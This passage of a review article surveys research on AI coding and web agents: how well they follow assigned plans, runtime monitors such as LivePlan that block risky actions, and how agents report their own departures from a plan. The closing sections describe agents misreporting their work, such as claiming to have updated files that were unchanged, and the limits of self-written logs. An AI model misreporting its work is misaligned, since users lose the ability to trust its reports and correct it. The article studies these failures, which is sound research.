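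### What happened when researchers changed the plan

Liu and colleagues calculated the score for 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on real bug reports from public software projects. They used four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) and eight settings, including the standard four-phase plan, no plan, and plans with phases removed, added or reordered.

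The models differed in how they followed the standard four-phase plan. Devstral-small almost always completed the phases in order but also did a lot of work outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 did hardly any work outside it but often skipped phases or took them out of order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy problems and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones.

For two of the models, runs that fixed the bug scored significantly higher on plan compliance than failed runs. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini could have been chance, and for GPT-5 mini the failed runs scored slightly higher. If an agent follows the plan mainly on hard problems, its most compliant runs will include many of its failures.

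All four models fixed fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, even though it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't fully follow it. But each model also fixed some bugs only without the plan, and between 4 and 16 of these per model remained after repeated runs to allow for chance. In the cases the researchers examined, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and kept trying to satisfy it, while without the plan it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. The researchers suspect that a model may have seen some of the answers in training.

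A poor plan generally did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no instructions than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase, so an incomplete plan can discourage a model from taking a step it would otherwise have taken. The size of the harm varied, and DeepSeek-V3 lost little without validation. Many of DeepSeek-R1's failures came from badly formatted commands that stopped the run.

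Reordering the plan's steps had less effect. When the plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small still reproduced it first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. It raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance score but hardly changed the other models' scores. The reminders may have helped those models mainly by bringing them back from irrelevant parts of the project.

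These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow plans better. On a harder set of problems, scores were 13 per cent lower on average, though only 31 problems were suitable for the comparison. The researchers wrote the plans and put them in the agent's standing instructions. No user had read or approved them, so the experiment shows how models respond to a plan they are given, not to one agreed with a user.

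### Stopping a departure as it happens

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a later system from the same group that checks each action before the agent carries it out. LivePlan divides departures from the plan and other signs of trouble into two kinds. It blocks an action if the agent is about to change code before locating the bug, finish without a fix, submit an untested fix, or keep looping. If the agent has only spent a long time on one phase or returned to a file, LivePlan lets it continue and adds advice.

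The designers have in effect listed the significant deviations for one kind of work. Unlike the compliance score, their list accounts for consequences, since an untested fix is more dangerous than a slow search.

LivePlan raised the share of bugs that agents fixed by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points across three models and two sets of problems, with an average gain of 9.9 points. It uses fixed rules to detect trouble, and a stronger model then usually writes the advice. With the same rules but only prewritten advice, the gains on the harder problems were 1.7 to 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 to 15.2 for the full system, so most of the benefit on those problems depended on the stronger model's advice. LivePlan sends its advice to the agent, so a user who wanted to know about a departure from the plan would need a separate message.

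### Declaring one approach and using another

An agent can also state how it will plan and then work differently. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), agents chose whether to follow a fixed plan, revise the plan after each step, divide the task into subgoals, or try several plans and pick the best result. The agent wrote a plan in the chosen style, and the same model then carried it out in an ordinary loop, one action at a time.

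Under a rule-based check, a plan counted as kept if the agent carried out all the scorable steps in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. On three sets of tasks, covering household simulations, web pages and software bugs, the three models kept 12 to 45 per cent of their plans. On a fourth set, also involving websites, they kept 42 to 68 per cent.

In the household tasks, agents kept 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra step is another chance to fail, but this decline was steeper than a constant success rate per step would produce. If an agent carried out each step with a probability of 83 per cent, it would keep 39 to 47 per cent of the shorter plans and 27 to 33 per cent of the longer ones.

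These percentages depend on deciding whether an agent kept its plan, which is hard to judge. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. A user and a developer could easily disagree about whether the agent in a given run had done what it promised.

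Oota and colleagues also built programs that force the agent to work in a particular style. With the model DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48 per cent with an unenforced plan to 92 per cent with the best enforced style. Much of that gain came from repeated attempts, because this style tries several plans for each task. The other enforced styles also helped. Success was 56 per cent with a fixed plan, 63 per cent with a plan that the agent revised after each step, and 84 per cent with the task divided into subgoals, or 96 per cent with subgoals and repeated attempts.

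### When the agent cannot do what it planned

Some agents fail to complete a plan because they can't carry out its steps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents high-level plans, based on experts' annotations, for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. The agent using GPT-5 nano, a small model, completed every step of only 38.5 per cent of the plans and succeeded at 36.4 per cent of the tasks. Agents using the other two models, also chosen for low cost, succeeded less often.

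About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to open an address directly led to pages that did not exist. When it got stuck, it often searched the web instead, which could take it to a different site from the one the user had named. Switching sites in this way is more like the drone with a failing rudder than the drone that turns toward Fire B. The user still needs to know about the switch, because an opening time from another site may be wrong.

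The agents also wrote their own plans, and could replan once after exploring the site. Their new plans matched the human ones less well. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps with a human counterpart fell from 71 to 65 per cent. But the agents completed more of their subgoals and succeeded at more tasks, because by the time they replanned they had learned what they could do on the site.

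*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the judgments that a single success rate combines. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Plan quality is whether the plan suits the goal, plan adherence is whether the actions follow the plan, and goal fulfilment is whether the user gets the desired result. Human reviewers sorted 281 known errors by a research agent and its search assistant into categories that could overlap. For that system, departing from the plan was a bigger problem than having a bad one. Sixty-five errors concerned plan adherence, 52 of them with a high impact, while 14 concerned plan quality, 3 of them with a high impact.

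Jia and colleagues used several language models as judges, each told to look for one kind of error. Together they found 95 per cent of the known errors, while a single general judge found about 54 per cent. The judge for plan adherence found 89 per cent of the errors in its category, but only 52 per cent of its alarms matched an error the reviewers had listed. Some of the other alarms pointed to real errors that the reviewers had missed, but a user would still have to check many false ones. The researchers could not use this judge on two other agents because those agents' records did not show an explicit plan.

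### When a departure is the right choice

An agent can follow a bad plan faithfully and fail. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests of LivePlan, a rival method had a stronger model read the record of an earlier run and write a new plan. The new plan required the agent to add code to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a fix, although it had solved the same problem earlier with its ordinary plan. An agent that noticed the mistake and looked elsewhere would have had a lower compliance score but a better chance of success.

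GPT-5 mini's tendency to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems looks like another reasonable departure. If the bug report already identifies the faulty line, a test to confirm the bug may add little. The web agents that replanned also had a good reason to depart from the human plans.

Plans still matter. The research agent's departures were mostly damaging, and all four of the coding models did better with the standard plan than without it. But a plan is a prediction made before the work starts, and some of what the agent learns later will contradict it. It is also hard for a reader to tell which plans will work. On the household tasks in Oota and colleagues' study, a language model's ratings of plan quality were only weakly related to success, with correlations of at most 0.18.

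Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using compliance to flag possible problems rather than trying to maximise it. Training an agent only to raise its compliance score would teach it to keep looking for the missing file, while training it only to finish tasks would give it no reason to respect a limit that the user had put in the plan. If the user approved the booking plan on condition that the payment system stayed untouched, a fix that rewrote the payment system would be a failure even if every date was correct.

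### What the score leaves out

A user who came back to the finished booking website would probably want to know whether the agent departed from the plan in any way that mattered, why it did so, and whether the site was still safe to use. The user could learn little of this from the compliance score.

The labels are too broad. If the agent changes the payment system as well as the date code, both changes count as patching and the score stays at 1. If it skips the reproduction test because the bug is obvious, and explains this to the user, the score falls to 0.83. The user would almost certainly care more about the change to the payment system.

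The score also counts only the first time each phase appears. An agent that completes all four phases, then makes one last edit and submits it without another test, still scores 1, although the user receives untested code. LivePlan's rule against submitting an untested fix is closer to what the user needs, provided the software checks for a test after the latest edit.

The score also doesn't reflect why the agent departed from the plan or whether it had permission. An agent that stopped to ask before leaving out a test gets the same score as one that left it out and hoped nobody would check. Comparing the run with the plan can identify a departure, but the agent still has to decide whether to mention it and what to say.

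### Do agents report their own departures?

If agents always reported their departures accurately, users could approve a plan, leave the agent alone and read about any changes afterwards. The Reddit reports give reason to doubt that they do, since Mittal and colleagues found 679 cases of agents misreporting what they had done, 10.3 per cent of the total. In one case, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but one was unchanged in practice because nothing used the new function. Survey participants rated this kind of misreporting as both relatively severe and hard to notice.

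These cases show that misreporting happens, but they don't show how often, because a user who believes a false report won't post about it and nobody counted the accurate reports. The studies of plan compliance, declared plans and web agents don't give a rate either, because they measured what agents did without comparing it with what the agents then told a user. Mittal and colleagues also searched for existing research on each kind of failure, and found that almost all the research on misreporting scored a model's output in settings where no user had delegated a task.

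The missing rate matters because users have to judge what it means when a report mentions no departure from the plan. Suppose an agent departs from its plan in 30 per cent of jobs and never reports a departure that did not happen. If it mentions 80 per cent of its departures, there is still an 8 per cent chance that a job with none reported had one. If it mentions only 20 per cent, that chance is 26 per cent, little lower than the 30 per cent the user would assume without a report.

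A decision log written by the agent has the same weakness, since an agent that misreports its work to the user can also misreport it in a file. Mittal and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software supply evidence such as screenshots or short replays, and group actions under the user's goals, because long raw logs are tiring to read. One of their participants had stopped relying on the agent's summaries and always checked the line-by-line record of changes before accepting any. That record would show the booking website's owner that the payment system had changed, but not why.
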